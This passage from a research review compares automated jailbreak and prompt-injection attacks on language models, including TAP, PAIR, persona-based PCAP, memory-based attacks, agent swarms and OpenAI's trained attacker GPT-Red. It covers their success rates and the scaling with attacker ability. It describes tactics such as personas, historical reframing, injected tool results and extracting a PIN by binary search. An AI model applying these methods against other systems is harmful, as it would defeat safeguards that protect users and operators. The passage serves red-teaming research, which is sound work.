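|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 92.3% | 94.2% | 90.4% | 94.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 73.1% | 65.4% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.6% | 92.3% | 88.5% | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96.2% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 38.5% | 40.4% | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.8% | 76.9% | 84.6% | 80.8% |
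| Average | 77.2% | 79.2% | 75.0% | 83.7% |

The hierarchy made almost no difference. Each of the 52 requests counts for 1.9 points. With the hierarchy, the attack succeeded on one more request against four targets, four more against Qwen3, and two fewer against Gemini. The program had only 52 requests, with ten queries each, to learn from, so the hierarchy might help more in a longer campaign.

Stored examples raised the average success rate by 8.7 points, mostly because the rate on GPT-4o mini rose by 38 points. The average gain on the other five targets was under 3 points. The GPT-4o mini gain is more than four standard errors from zero, but chance may explain part of its size. When the team ran TRAP's main version three times on 30 requests against GPT-4o mini, the success rate varied by 10 points.

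The memory initially held many successful jailbreaks from other attack methods, public collections and the team's manual attempts, so the gain from stored examples doesn't show that the attack learned from its own experience. The team removed copies and near-duplicates of the test requests, but much of other people's work remained. The version without stored examples also used tactics and templates derived from earlier successful jailbreaks, so its results don't show how an attacker without this knowledge would perform.

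TRAP's main version adds its new successes to the memory as it runs. On the same 52 requests, it averaged 77.9%, compared with 83.7% for the version with a fixed memory. On GPT-4o mini, the figures were 44.2% and 61.5%, respectively. Chance could explain the difference, but there is no sign here that adding new successes helped.

*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of learning from experience. Its attack, MemoAttack, records how often each stored tactic has worked and retires those that stop working. Over 400 requests against Qwen3.5, the average number of attempts per request fell from about 20 to 11 as the memory grew. The requests were in random order, so the later ones are unlikely to have been easier.

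MemoAttack also succeeded more often than three other attacks with the same limits on depth, width, branching and attempts. On Kimi K2.5, it succeeded on 95% of 150 requests, compared with 85% for GAP, 75% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 55% for TAP. TAP is the only one of the four without a memory that carries over between requests, but its result is unreliable because its success rate varied so much across the three sets of 50 requests. The standard deviation was 23 points, whereas the choice of requests alone should produce about 7.

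Tactics stored with one attacker model can also be useful to others. In *ASTRA* (2025), a library of tactics built with GLM-4.5 remained highly effective when other models used it. Supplying a moderate number of tactics at a time was enough.

Having good tactics may also matter more than choosing well among them. *A Multimodal Automatic Redteaming Evaluation based on Atomic Jailbreak Strategy Decoupling* (2026) tested this with an attack that combines text and images. The attack succeeded on 100% of requests when a planner chose the tactics, after 1.9 queries on average, and on 94% when they were chosen at random, after 3.2 queries. A version with no planner, which apparently used no tactics either, succeeded on 8%. The first two success rates are so close to 100% that they understate the planner's value, which shows mainly in the number of queries.

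### Giving the attacker an identity

Some teams give the attacker model a persona. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) added personas to RainbowPlus, an algorithm that rewrites a pool of starting prompts using different categories of harm and styles of attack. GPT-4o served as attacker, target and judge, and each version of the algorithm wrote 2,000 prompts. The success rate here is the share of individual prompts that worked, so extra attempts can't inflate it.

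Without a persona, 11% of the prompts succeeded. Two personas of everyday users, a stay-at-home mother and a yoga instructor, each raised this to 13%. Two expert personas raised it further, to 18% with a political strategist and 28% with a historical revisionist. In a larger study with six targets, *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) found average success rates of 15.3% without a persona and 25.7% with the historical revisionist. The everyday personas averaged 14.3% and 13.3%, slightly worse than no persona.

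Giving the attacker an identity therefore doesn't help by itself. Deng and colleagues suggest that a persona's stated motives and skills raise the success rate, while details such as age and family mostly make the prompts more varied. The best persona moved requests into earlier historical periods. RainbowPlus's successful prompts already tended to have historical settings without any persona, so this persona may also have helped by making the attacker use an effective tactic more often.

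*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (Morasso, Hameed and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to TAP. Its method, PCAP, keeps TAP's branching and pruning but gives the attacker a persona, two tactics and a version of the request reworded to suit the persona. PCAP runs six such searches in parallel for each request. GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, was both the target and the judge. The table shows average success rates over three runs with 50 requests, and the average number of queries in brackets.

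| Attacker model | TAP | PCAP, fixed phrase kept | PCAP, fixed phrase removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.7% (56) | 96.6% (133) | 97.3% (90) |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 88.7% (37) | 81.2% (262) | 98.7% (169) |
| Granite 4.0 H Tiny | 41.0% (69) | 89.2% (222) | 98.0% (136) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94.0% (30) | 98.0% (130) | 100% (88) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 69.3% (53) | 95.2% (144) | 99.3% (99) |

The fixed phrase in the table comes from TAP's attacker system prompt, which specifies how the target's reply should begin. Some attacker models copied the phrase into their prompts instead of looking for better approaches. Removing it raised PCAP's success rate by 1 to 17 points and cut the number of queries by 31% to 39%, depending on the attacker. Changing a single phrase in the instructions can affect results as much as many of the changes that researchers present as new algorithms.

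The phrase also complicates the comparison between PCAP and TAP. PCAP's headline results come from the version without it, while TAP appears to have kept it. When both included the phrase and Granite 3.3 8B was the attacker, PCAP did worse than TAP despite using seven times as many queries.

The personas' effect is also hard to separate from that of the extra searches. With these settings, one TAP tree can send at most 249 queries, while six can send almost 1,500. If six plain TAP trees failed independently of each other, at least one would succeed on 99% of requests with Llama as the attacker and on 96% with Granite 4.0 H Tiny. The real figures would be lower because some requests are hard for every tree, but repetition could still account for much of the improvement. Counting successful prompts per query partly corrects for the extra searches. By that measure, PCAP beat TAP with four of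 the five attackers when the phrase was removed, but with only two when it was kept.

In a smaller test, Morasso and colleagues added descriptions and examples of tactics to TAP's attacker system prompt, without personas or parallel searches. With Llama as the attacker, this raised the success rate by 34.7 points, nearly as much as the 39.6 points for full PCAP. With Granite 3.3 8B, which already succeeded on 89% of requests, the gain was 7.3 points. If the fixed phrase was missing only from the version with the added tactics, some of the gain would be due to its removal. Personas alone mainly increased the number of successful prompts per request, which six parallel searches would be expected to do even without personas.

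The added tactics also made successful prompts more varied. TAP's successful prompts relied heavily on role-play, much as PAIR's had with Vicuna, while PCAP's were spread more evenly over several tactics. Giving each persona two, three or four tactics made little difference, but nearly all of these versions succeeded on more than 90% of requests, which left little room for a difference to show.

These success rates don't carry over to other studies. In TRAP's experiments, TAP succeeded on none of 520 requests against the same target, GPT-OSS 120B, compared with 41% to 94% here. The two studies used different judges and attacker models, and either could explain the difference.

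### Swapping instructions between algorithms

No published study appears to have used one algorithm's attacker system prompt in another while keeping the search, models, judge and query budget the same. Existing experiments cover only parts of this test. Mehrotra and colleagues varied the search under the same instructions and found that branching added 36 points to TAP's success rate on GPT-4 Turbo. Morasso and colleagues added tactics to the instructions while keeping the search the same, and the largest gain was 35 points, for TAP on GPT-OSS 120B.

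The two effects can't be compared directly, even though they look equally large, because they come from different attackers, targets and starting success rates. A direct test would run PAIR and TAP on the same target, each with and without the added tactics. PAIR with the added tactics would be the most informative condition, because it would show whether a simple search with better instructions can match tree search.

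## How much depends on the attacker model

The attacker model has to turn its instructions into prompts, so its ability may limit what better instructions or a wider search can achieve. Chao and colleagues ran PAIR with three attacker models against Vicuna-13B. Each attacker got the same 100 requests and up to 90 queries per request. The last column of the table again assumes that failed requests used all 90 queries.

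| Attacker model | Listed size (parameters) | Success rate | Queries per success | Queries per jailbreak, including failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 56 billion | 88% | 10.0 | 22 |
| Vicuna | 13 billion | 78% | 20.0 | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 69% | 28.6 | 69 |

Mixtral needed about half as many queries per jailbreak as Vicuna. The success rates differ less because the target is easy.

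GPT-3.5 did worst, although it is listed as by far the largest of the three models. It trailed Mixtral by 19 points, which is more than three standard errors. The other two gaps, of 10 and 9 points, are each less than two standard errors and could be due to chance.

Chao and colleagues suggest that safety training made GPT-3.5 a weaker attacker, since Mixtral and Vicuna have no comparable training. GPT-3.5 may have refused to write some attack prompts or toned them down. They also suspect that formatting errors contributed, which were harder to prevent on a closed model. In the first round, GPT-3.5 tended to assess an earlier attempt that didn't exist.

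Refusals and formatting errors can hide a model's skill at writing jailbreaks. Suppose one attacker's usable prompts work 10% of the time, but it refuses or breaks the format in 60% of rounds. Another attacker produces a usable prompt every round, and its prompts work 5% of the time. The first attacker succeeds in only 4% of rounds, so it looks worse even though its usable prompts work twice as often. A researcher could separate skill from these failures by reporting how often each attacker produced a usable prompt and how often those prompts worked.

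The same problem may have affected Morasso and colleagues' experiments with TAP, which succeeded on 89% of requests with Granite 3.3 8B as the attacker and only 58% with the much larger Llama 3.3 70B. Llama may have refused more often or been more likely to copy the fixed phrase in TAP's instructions.

### Hundreds of pairs of models

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov and colleagues avoided attacker refusals by using open models modified not to refuse. The modification seems to have changed the models' benchmark scores by only a few points. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs, covering 29 targets, on requests from *HarmBench*. The attacks were PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and PAP, which rewords a request using persuasion techniques. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, on which random guessing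 scores about 10%.

*Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), the first version of the same paper, covers 27 targets and two of the attacks, PAIR and Crescendo. It tests each pair of models on up to 50 requests. For each request, PAIR ran five streams of five rounds (25 attempts) and Crescendo ran three conversations of eight turns (24 attempts).

The same model served as both attacker and judge during the search, so searches with a weak attacker also had a weak judge. This probably made little difference to the success rates, because the searches did not stop early and changing the judge had almost no effect on success over all 25 attempts.

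Average success across targets rose almost linearly with the attacker's MMLU-Pro score. Success fell sharply when the target was more capable than the attacker. An attacker's social science scores predicted its success better than its science and mathematics scores, although both correlations were high.

Panfilov and colleagues suggest that good attackers rely on psychological insight and persuasion, which is plausible, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. They cover only about two dozen attackers, and a model that scores well in one subject usually scores well in the others, so small differences between the correlations may not mean much. The attacks may also have favoured persuasion, since PAP is built around it and two of PAIR's three tactics are appeals to logic and authority. An attack that relied on code or disguised text might correlate with different subjects.

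### From ability to success rate

Panfilov and colleagues express the relationship with logits. The logit of a number x between 0 and 1 is

logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)),

which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. If a is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score and t is the target's, the capability gap is

gap = logit(a) − logit(t).

A gap of 1 could mean an attacker that scores 73% and a target that scores 50%. The logit gives more weight to improvements near the top of the scale. Going from 20% to 30% adds 0.5 to the logit, while going from 89% to 99% adds 2.5, because the second change removes most of the remaining errors.

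For each target, the team then fitted a straight line,

logit(ASR) = k × gap + c,

where k is the slope and c, the intercept, determines the success rate when the two models are equally capable. Each extra unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by e^k. A success rate of 0% or 100% has no finite logit, so with 50 requests the team replaced these values with 1% and 99%.

The logit definition of the gap fits the data about as well as the alternatives. In *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming*, the lines fitted with it explained 64% of the variation in logit(ASR) on average, compared with 66% for the ratio of the two scores and 61% for the plain difference. Panfilov and colleagues expect the logit version to work better for very capable models, but few of the models they tested scored near the top of the scale.

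The median fit across targets has a slope of 1.73 and a second parameter of −0.79. If the second parameter is the intercept c, the attack succeeds on 31% of requests at equal ability, 72% at a gap of +1 and 7% at −1.

However, these percentages don't match the fits for individual targets. The first version of the paper gives similar median parameters, 1.5 and −0.7, and lists the fit for every target. Leaving out four outliers, as the team did, the median intercept is about +1.2, which corresponds to a success rate of 77% at equal ability. The median gap at which the lines cross 50% is −0.74, close to the published −0.7. The second parameter therefore seems to be this crossing point, not the intercept. If the revised paper uses the same convention, its median fit is

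logit(ASR) = 1.73 × (gap + 0.79).

| Capability gap | ASR if −0.79 is the intercept | ASR if −0.79 is the crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 72% | 96% |
| 0 | 31% | 80% |
| −1 | 7% | 41% |
| −2 | 1% | 11% |

Both readings have the same slope, so a better attacker improves the odds by the same amount under either. They differ in how weak an attacker can be before it stops being useful. The second reading fits the individual results better, and under it an attacker can be clearly less capable than its target and still succeed on many requests.

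This matters for the paper's forecast that human red-teamers will become less effective as models overtake them. Its first version assumes a human expert would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro. Against a target that scores 95%, the revised fit predicts the expert would succeed on 11% of requests if −0.79 is the intercept and 51% if it is the crossing point. Both forecasts assume that people attack much as PAIR does. Panfilov and colleagues note that people also carry what they learn from one request over to the next, which their versions of PAIR and Crescendo don't do.

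### Targets that don't fit the pattern

The four outliers are early Llama models (Llama-2 in three sizes and Llama-3-8B). They resisted much more capable attackers. The table uses the first version's fits to show how often an equally capable attacker would succeed against these and several other targets.

| Target | Predicted ASR at equal ability |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 2% |
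| Llama-2-70B | 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% |
| Vicuna-7B | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% |

Even at a gap of +2, the fit for Llama-2-7B predicts a success rate of only 14%. The exact figures are unreliable because nearly half of the model's measured success rates fell outside the fit's 95% prediction intervals, but the model is clearly resistant. Extensive safety training is the most likely reason. The team also gave every target the safety instructions written for Llama 2, which may have helped the Llama 2 models most.

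Differences between targets can therefore outweigh large differences between attackers. An attacker that breaks Qwen2.5-7B almost every time may hardly ever break Llama-2-7B, even though neither is a highly capable model by current standards. This is a problem for any forecast based only on the capability gap, because a developer's safety training choices can move a model far from the median line.

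The line also fit poorly for some of the most capable targets. It explained only about 30% of the variation in success rates between attackers for OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 80% for most of the Qwen models. o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the newest targets in the study, and the leading models of late 2026 are even more capable.

### Changing the algorithm instead

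In the revised paper, when the algorithms made about the same number of attempts, TAP had the highest overall success rate and PAIR came close. Crescendo and PAP did worse overall but better on some robust targets. In the first version, which compared only PAIR and Crescendo, the choice of algorithm mainly shifted the median line sideways and barely changed its slope, so PAIR could succeed at a capability gap where Crescendo could not.

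A change of algorithm can therefore be expressed as an equivalent change in the attacker's ability. With a slope of 1.73, TAP's average lead over PAIR in *HarmBench* (45.2% against 40.7%) is equivalent to a change of 0.11 in the capability gap, or about the same as raising an attacker's MMLU-Pro score from 50% to 53%. The largest lead that Mehrotra and colleagues found (84% against 44%) corresponds to a change of 1.1, or an increase from 50% to 75%. This conversion is rough because it applies a slope from one study to results from others. TAP's larger query budget may also explain part of the lead that Mehrotra and colleagues found.

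The attackers in Panfilov and colleagues' study covered a wider range of capability. Llama-3.2-1B scored roughly 20% on MMLU-Pro and Llama-3.3-70B roughly 65%, a difference of 2.0 in logits. For a median target as capable as the 70B model, the second reading of the fit predicts that the 1B attacker succeeds on 11% of requests and the 70B attacker on 80%. Over the ranges tested, the attacker model affected success more than the choice of algorithm did.

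That conclusion depends on how different the options were. The attackers ranged from 1-billion-parameter models to models at least 70 times as large, while the algorithms had a lot in common. All four use a language model to write fluent prompts, and PAIR and TAP normally give it the same instructions. The effect would be much smaller between two similar attackers. If one scores 60% and the other 65%, the fit predicts a difference of at most 9 points in success. Switching from PAIR to TAP or adding tactics to the instructions could then easily matter more.

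PAIR's lead over Crescendo is less certain than the totals suggest. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* reports that PAIR did better in 490 pairs of models and Crescendo in 83. But the team ran Crescendo on only some of the pairs to save money, so the 490 may include pairs tested only with PAIR. The comparison of the two lines avoids this problem because it uses only pairs tested with both attacks.

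Comparing attacks at an equal number of queries also favours those that ask directly. Every PAIR prompt is a full attempt at the request, while Crescendo spends the early turns of each conversation on harmless questions. With 24 queries, Crescendo gets only three conversations in which to build up to the harmful request. Counting queries is still reasonable if the target's developer limits or monitors them.

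Crescendo's original paper reported strong results, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to its use of GPT-4 as the attacker. If they are right, the success credited to the escalating conversation was partly due to a capable attacker model. Crescendo may also depend more on the attacker's capability than PAIR does, because its attacker has to plan over several turns. This would fit Dheekonda and colleagues' later results, in which Crescendo succeeded on every request with Kimi K2 as the attacker and needed fewer trials than TAP.

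A more elaborate algorithm also helps more against some newer targets than others. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) compares TAP with PAP, run as a single persuasive prompt with no feedback or search.

| Target | TAP | PAP |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 3.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 5.0% | 0.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 7.6% |

These rates are shares of individual attempts, so they can't be compared with the shares of requests above. TAP succeeded about 12 times as often as PAP against Fable 5, but only slightly more often against Fable 5.1. A single average for the advantage of tree search would hide this difference.

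### Is general ability the cause?

The study provides stronger evidence about the attacker's ability than about the target's. Each fit covers a single target, whose score is constant and only shifts the intercept, so the line could fit perfectly even if the target's ability made no difference. The claim that more capable targets are harder to break therefore depends on comparisons between targets, which also differ in their safety training.

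Comparing models from the same family reduces this problem but doesn't clearly support the claim. When attacker and target are equally capable, the fits predict that the attacker would break Llama-3.1-8B on 39% of requests and Llama-3.1-70B on 82%. If the capability gap were all that mattered, these rates would be the same. The larger model was easier to break than its ability would suggest, so a single line for both would overstate how much its extra ability protected it.

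The link between an attacker's MMLU-Pro score and its success could also have several causes. Models with high scores are usually larger and better at following long instructions. The team counted a badly formatted reply as a failed attempt, so weaker attackers may have lost part of their budget to formatting errors, as GPT-3.5 may have in PAIR. Reporting success per usable prompt would show how much of the trend remains without these errors. A stronger test would be to improve one skill, such as persuasion or instruction following, while keeping the rest of the model as similar as possible.

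Selecting the best attack for each pair also makes success look higher. The team fitted its main lines to the highest success rate among the algorithms, which makes sense for estimating the worst case. But if four attacks each had a true success rate of 50%, the best measured rate on 50 requests would average about 57% if their errors were independent. The real effect should be smaller, because all four attacks are tested on the same requests and their errors are probably correlated. The lines therefore show how well an attacker does by trying several algorithms and keeping the best result, not how well any one algorithm typically does.

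Finally, special training could make a model a better attacker without making it more capable in general, and its MMLU-Pro score would not reflect the change. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this, though they note that attackers trained against one target have often done poorly against newer ones. Wallace and colleagues have since reported that their specially trained attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 with the same number of calls to the target. General ability still seems to matter among recent models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that more capable models were better at prompt injection, although success there correlated with skill at cybersecurity tasks.

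## Attackers that direct their own search

In PAIR and TAP, an ordinary program controls the search and the attacker model only writes prompts. When the attacker is an agent, meaning a language model that works in a loop and calls tools, it makes many of the search decisions itself. It can choose whether to test a draft or keep editing it, and whether to abandon an idea after one refusal or pursue it for twenty rounds. Replacing the attacker model then changes both the prompts and the search, which makes their effects harder to separate.

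The two main studies of such attackers, from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly concern prompt injection, in which the attacker tries to make the target break the instructions it should follow. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, the Google DeepMind study, treats prompt injection and jailbreaking as fundamentally different problems, although some attack strategies work for both. An injected instruction may ask for something harmless, so the target's training to refuse harmful requests may not apply. A program can often check exactly whether an injection worked, and a failed injection tends to reveal more to the attacker than a flat refusal does. The finding that feedback helps an attacker may well apply to jailbreaks too, but the size of the effect will probably differ.

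### How an agent runs a search

GPT-Red, the OpenAI attacker that Wallace and colleagues describe, has two tools. The first is a terminal, which it uses to write a draft attack to a file. The second inserts the draft at a fixed place in the target's task, runs the target and returns what the target did, along with feedback from judge models and often the probabilities of the target's words. GPT-Red can then edit the file and test it again, or submit the attack.

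The terminal also lets the attacker write its own search program. In one recorded run, the target had to pick out the first car brand in a message, and the attacker wanted it to pick the wrong one. The attacker wrote a script that sent five variants of its message five times each and counted the replies. Four variants worked every time and the fifth worked once. Neither PAIR nor TAP runs repeated trials like this.

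*RedEvoAgent* (2026) gives the attacker whole attack algorithms as tools. At each step, the attacker can apply one of seven tools, including GCG and a role-play rewriter, to its current prompt, or send the prompt to the target. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of the size of the search. Twenty steps could include two queries or nineteen, and one script can send dozens, so a fair comparison has to count queries.

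### Sequential queries against independent ones

Wallace and colleagues tested whether an attacker does better when it can see the results of its earlier attempts. The attacker was an internal model without the usual safety training, and they did not train it further. The target, a GPT-5-series model, had a high-priority instruction, such as never to reveal a PIN, and the attacker wrote a lower-priority message meant to make the target break that instruction. In one version, the attacker made N independent attempts (best-of-N). In the other, the same attacker queried the target N times in sequence and could use each result to write the next attempt.

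Wallace and colleagues found that more queries helped both versions, but the sequential attacker succeeded more often at the same number of queries, and its lead grew as that number increased. In PAIR's results on Vicuna, by contrast, later rounds added little. The published tests of PAIR don't compare sequential and non-sequential versions at the same number of queries.

The PIN task shows how much informative feedback can help an attacker. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, so guessing without repeats takes about 5,000 attempts on average. If the target can be tricked into revealing whether the PIN lies in the upper or lower half of a range, 14 answers are enough. GPT-Red learned to search for a PIN this way, dividing the remaining possibilities into groups. A jailbreak attacker that gets the same refusal to every prompt can't narrow its search like this.

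The sequential attacker may also have had an advantage regardless of the target's replies, because it could see its earlier attempts and avoid repeating them, while independent attempts can be near-copies of each other. A third version, in which the attacker sees its earlier prompts but not the results, would show how much of the lead comes from variety alone.

Some successes in tasks like these may reflect flaws in the scoring. One target had been told not to output Unicode symbols. The attacker asked it to reply in Chinese, and the checker counted the reply as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities. An attacker that learns from results can discover a weakness in the checker as easily as one in the target, so this problem could inflate the sequential attacker's success rate more than the other attacker's.

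### Access to the target and training

A second experiment used scenarios from a 2025 prompt injection competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it wrote a single attack per scenario without access to the target, and much better when it had access. GPT-Red, which also had access, did best. In OpenAI's announcement, Wallace and colleagues report that it succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. They caution in the paper that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

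Comparing GPT-5.5 with and without access isolates the effect of search, because the model stays the same. But this is search in a broad sense, since access gives the attacker both feedback and more attempts. Only the earlier experiment, which used equal numbers of queries, separates their effects.

Comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 when both can query the target isolates the effect of training more closely. OpenAI built GPT-Red by training GPT-5.5 further through self-play, in which the attacker and targets learn at the same time. The attacker is rewarded for valid attacks, and the targets are rewarded for resisting them and finishing their original task. GPT-Red tends to query the target more often than GPT-5.5, which could by itself raise its success rate. However, it still leads when both make the same number of queries, so the extra queries don't fully explain its advantage.

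Training could have taught GPT-Red to write better attacks, to search better, or both. The most useful missing test would have GPT-Red write a single attack per scenario without access. If it beat GPT-5.5 in that test by as much as it does with access, most of the gain would come from writing better attacks.

Wallace and colleagues offer some evidence for each explanation. The attacker wrote crude commands to ignore previous instructions early in training and elaborate deceptions only later, so the content of its prompts clearly changed. But in an early training run against nine fixed targets, attacks that worked on one target often failed on the others. If the attacker had only memorized a few strong prompts, they would have transferred better, so it seems to have learned to probe each target for its own weaknesses.

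GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 also used the same tools in a test on ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. Both could choose which task to attack next and apply lessons from one task to another. They progressed similarly on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks. The size of the gap is uncertain because the test had only ten tasks and three runs per attacker. Still, the pattern suggests that testing only on easy targets would miss much of what training adds.

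An attacker can also do most of its searching away from the real target. GPT-Red practiced on a simulation of an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office, then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. A query budget that counts only messages to the live system would omit the simulated attempts, which made up most of the search.

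These results may overstate how well GPT-Red would do at jailbreaking, which the experiments above don't measure. Its training included conversations in which it tried to obtain harmful answers, but it included more prompt injection.

### Eight teams of two agents

Google DeepMind's attacker, from November 2026, is a swarm of 16 agents in eight teams of two. All 16 run the same attacker model and work in parallel on the same scenario. Each can test up to 20 attacks, so the swarm makes at most 320 queries per scenario. Each agent can read rankings of the best attacks so far, post notes for its teammate, and read summaries of the other teams' notes. The search stops when any agent succeeds.

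Each team starts with a strategy from a database. Each entry describes a strategy and gives examples of attacks that used it successfully. The agents may depart from their assigned strategy.

In each of the 100 scenarios, a user asks the target for something, such as booking a tutoring session, and the attacker edits the result of the last tool the target used. The attack succeeds if the target then makes a specific unrelated tool call, such as recording a blood pressure reading, with almost exactly the right details. A program gives 0.4 points for calling the right tool and up to 0.6 more for getting the details right, so an agent can tell a near miss from a complete failure.

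The results suggest that the swarm's attacks improved as the search went on. With Gemini 4 Argon as both attacker and target, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* reports success on 13% of scenarios within 150 queries and 34% within 320. If each scenario had a fixed chance of success per query, the rate after 320 queries could be at most

1 − 0.87^(320/150) ≈ 26%,

and lower if some scenarios were harder than others. Against Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 90%, and the swarm went from 66% to exactly 90%, even though the scenarios surely differed in difficulty. The excess on Argon is only eight scenarios, so chance may explain part of it. Still, best-of-N attacks normally fall well short of this ceiling.

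It is unclear how much the swarm itself contributed. The reported tables don't compare it with a single agent given the same 320 queries, or with 16 agents that can't see each other's results. The improvement during the search could come from agents sharing notes and rankings, or from each agent learning from its own attempts.

The only comparison with another attack used 80 scenarios from a public benchmark, with the open model GLM-5.3 as the attacker. Within 25 queries, a version of the swarm attack succeeded on six scenarios and an earlier adaptive attack succeeded on two. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the two attacks differ in more than the number of agents.

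### Prompt content, model ability and memory

The most useful experiment in the DeepMind study varied the attacker model and the strategy database separately. Gemini 3.8 Flash was always the target and also served as the weaker attacker. The table gives success rates within 150 queries, calculated from the study's figures for how often the target resisted.

| Attacker model | Empty database, never updated | Prepared database, never updated | Database empty at first, updated during the run |
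|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9% | 27% | 39% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 65% | 66% | 95% |

The first two columns test model ability and prompt content in a two-by-two design. The prepared database added 18 points for the weaker attacker and one point for the stronger, an average of 9.5 points. Switching to the stronger model added 56 points with the empty database and 39 with the prepared one, an average of 47.5 points. In this experiment, the choice of attacker model had about five times as large an effect as the prepared strategies.

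The attacker and the database also seem to interact, since the database helped the weaker attacker by 17 points more than the stronger one. With 100 scenarios per cell, that difference is about two standard errors, so an interaction is likely but not certain. Lack of room for improvement can't explain the difference, because the stronger attacker reached 95% in the third column. Argon may have been able to work out the stored strategies for itself. The strategies may also have been out of date, since the team built the database in runs on an older version of Gemini.

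The database affects the search as well as the content of the prompts. When it is empty, all eight teams start with the same general instruction to explore, much as PAIR's streams all start from the same history. Stored strategies can give the teams different starting points. Some of the weaker attacker's 18 points may therefore come from this variety, which a list of arbitrary but different suggestions might also provide.

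The third column shows results with memory across tasks. After a success, the program compares the winning attack with the stored strategies. If the attack matches none of them, a model writes a new entry that the attacker can use in later scenarios. Memory added 30 points for each attacker compared with a database that stayed empty. It therefore helped the stronger attacker far more than prepared advice did.

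Unlike the prepared database, the updated one holds strategies that the attacker's own search found and that worked on the current target. Argon's database probably contained better strategies than the weaker model's. Giving the weaker model Argon's database would show how much of the 56-point gap between the two models in the third column comes from finding good strategies and how much from using them.

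The 95% also applies to a campaign of 100 related attacks. An attacker with a single goal and no stored experience should expect closer to 65%. Searches could continue to 320 queries, so a strategy found at the 300th query would count as a failure for its own scenario in this table but still help with later ones. One lucky discovery could also affect dozens of later results, so the uncertainty is larger than a formula for independent scenarios would give. Repeating the run with the scenarios in different orders would show how much larger.

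The effect of model ability, a 56-point advantage for Argon, is partly an effect of search. In the agents' records, Argon consulted the rankings more often after trying the prepared strategies, so its agents focused on promising ideas sooner. It was also better at wording the injected text and at making the unwanted tool call look necessary for the user's task.

Attack success did not rise steadily with the attacker model's ability. With the prepared database, three successive Flash models succeeded against Gemini 3.8 Flash in 24%, 23% and 27% of scenarios, while Argon succeeded in 66%. The four attackers differ in too many ways to tell which skill caused Argon's higher rate.

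Building up a memory during an attack is an older idea from jailbreaking. *AutoDAN-Turbo* (2024) starts with no strategies and compares consecutive attempts. If a change in the prompt raised the judge's score, the program stores the change as a strategy for later requests. MemoAttack is a more recent jailbreak attack. Its number of attempts per request fell by almost half as its memory grew, which suggests that the benefit of memory carries over from prompt injection to jailbreaking. Zhang and colleagues compared it on Kimi K2.5 with GAP, which also reuses earlier successes. MemoAttack succeeded on every request that GAP did, plus 16 more. How an attack manages its memory may therefore matter too, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

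### Reasoning models without a search algorithm

In jailbreak experiments that Hagendorff and colleagues first released in 2025, four reasoning models planned their own attacks without an external search algorithm. Such models work through a problem in hidden text before they answer. Each one held ordinary conversations with nine targets, covering 70 harmful requests. The attacker's instructions stated the request, suggested persuasion tactics and explained how to handle refusals. After an opening greeting, the attacker had ten turns. No program branched, pruned or restarted the conversation, and the judges scored it without guiding it.

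The headline success rate of 97% counts a request as a success if at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairs produced a reply with the highest harm score. If each of the 36 conversations had an independent 10% chance of success, about 98% of requests would succeed at least once.

Individual attackers' success rates were 90% for DeepSeek-R1, 87% for Grok 3 Mini, 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 13% for Qwen3 235B. These rates too seem to count success against any of the nine targets. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker the most harmful kind of reply on 90% of requests, while Claude 4 Sonnet did so on only 3%.

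Two control experiments suggest that the attackers needed both detailed instructions and the ability to use them. An attacker given only a brief order to jailbreak the target appeared unable to succeed. DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning step, received the full instructions but got only four top-scoring replies out of 900.

Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential, but the evidence is weak. The 900 replies came from only ten requests, so the four successes could cover as many as four of the ten. Conversations led by DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason, also had a higher average harm score than those led by Qwen3 235B, which does (0.89 versus 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 5), so a reasoning step is evidently not enough by itself. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics to the target, and sometimes lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

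Most of the persuasion tactics the attacker models used were already in their instructions, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little further creativity. The attackers seem to have contributed by choosing which tactics to use and when during the conversation, which is a form of search even though no program directs it.

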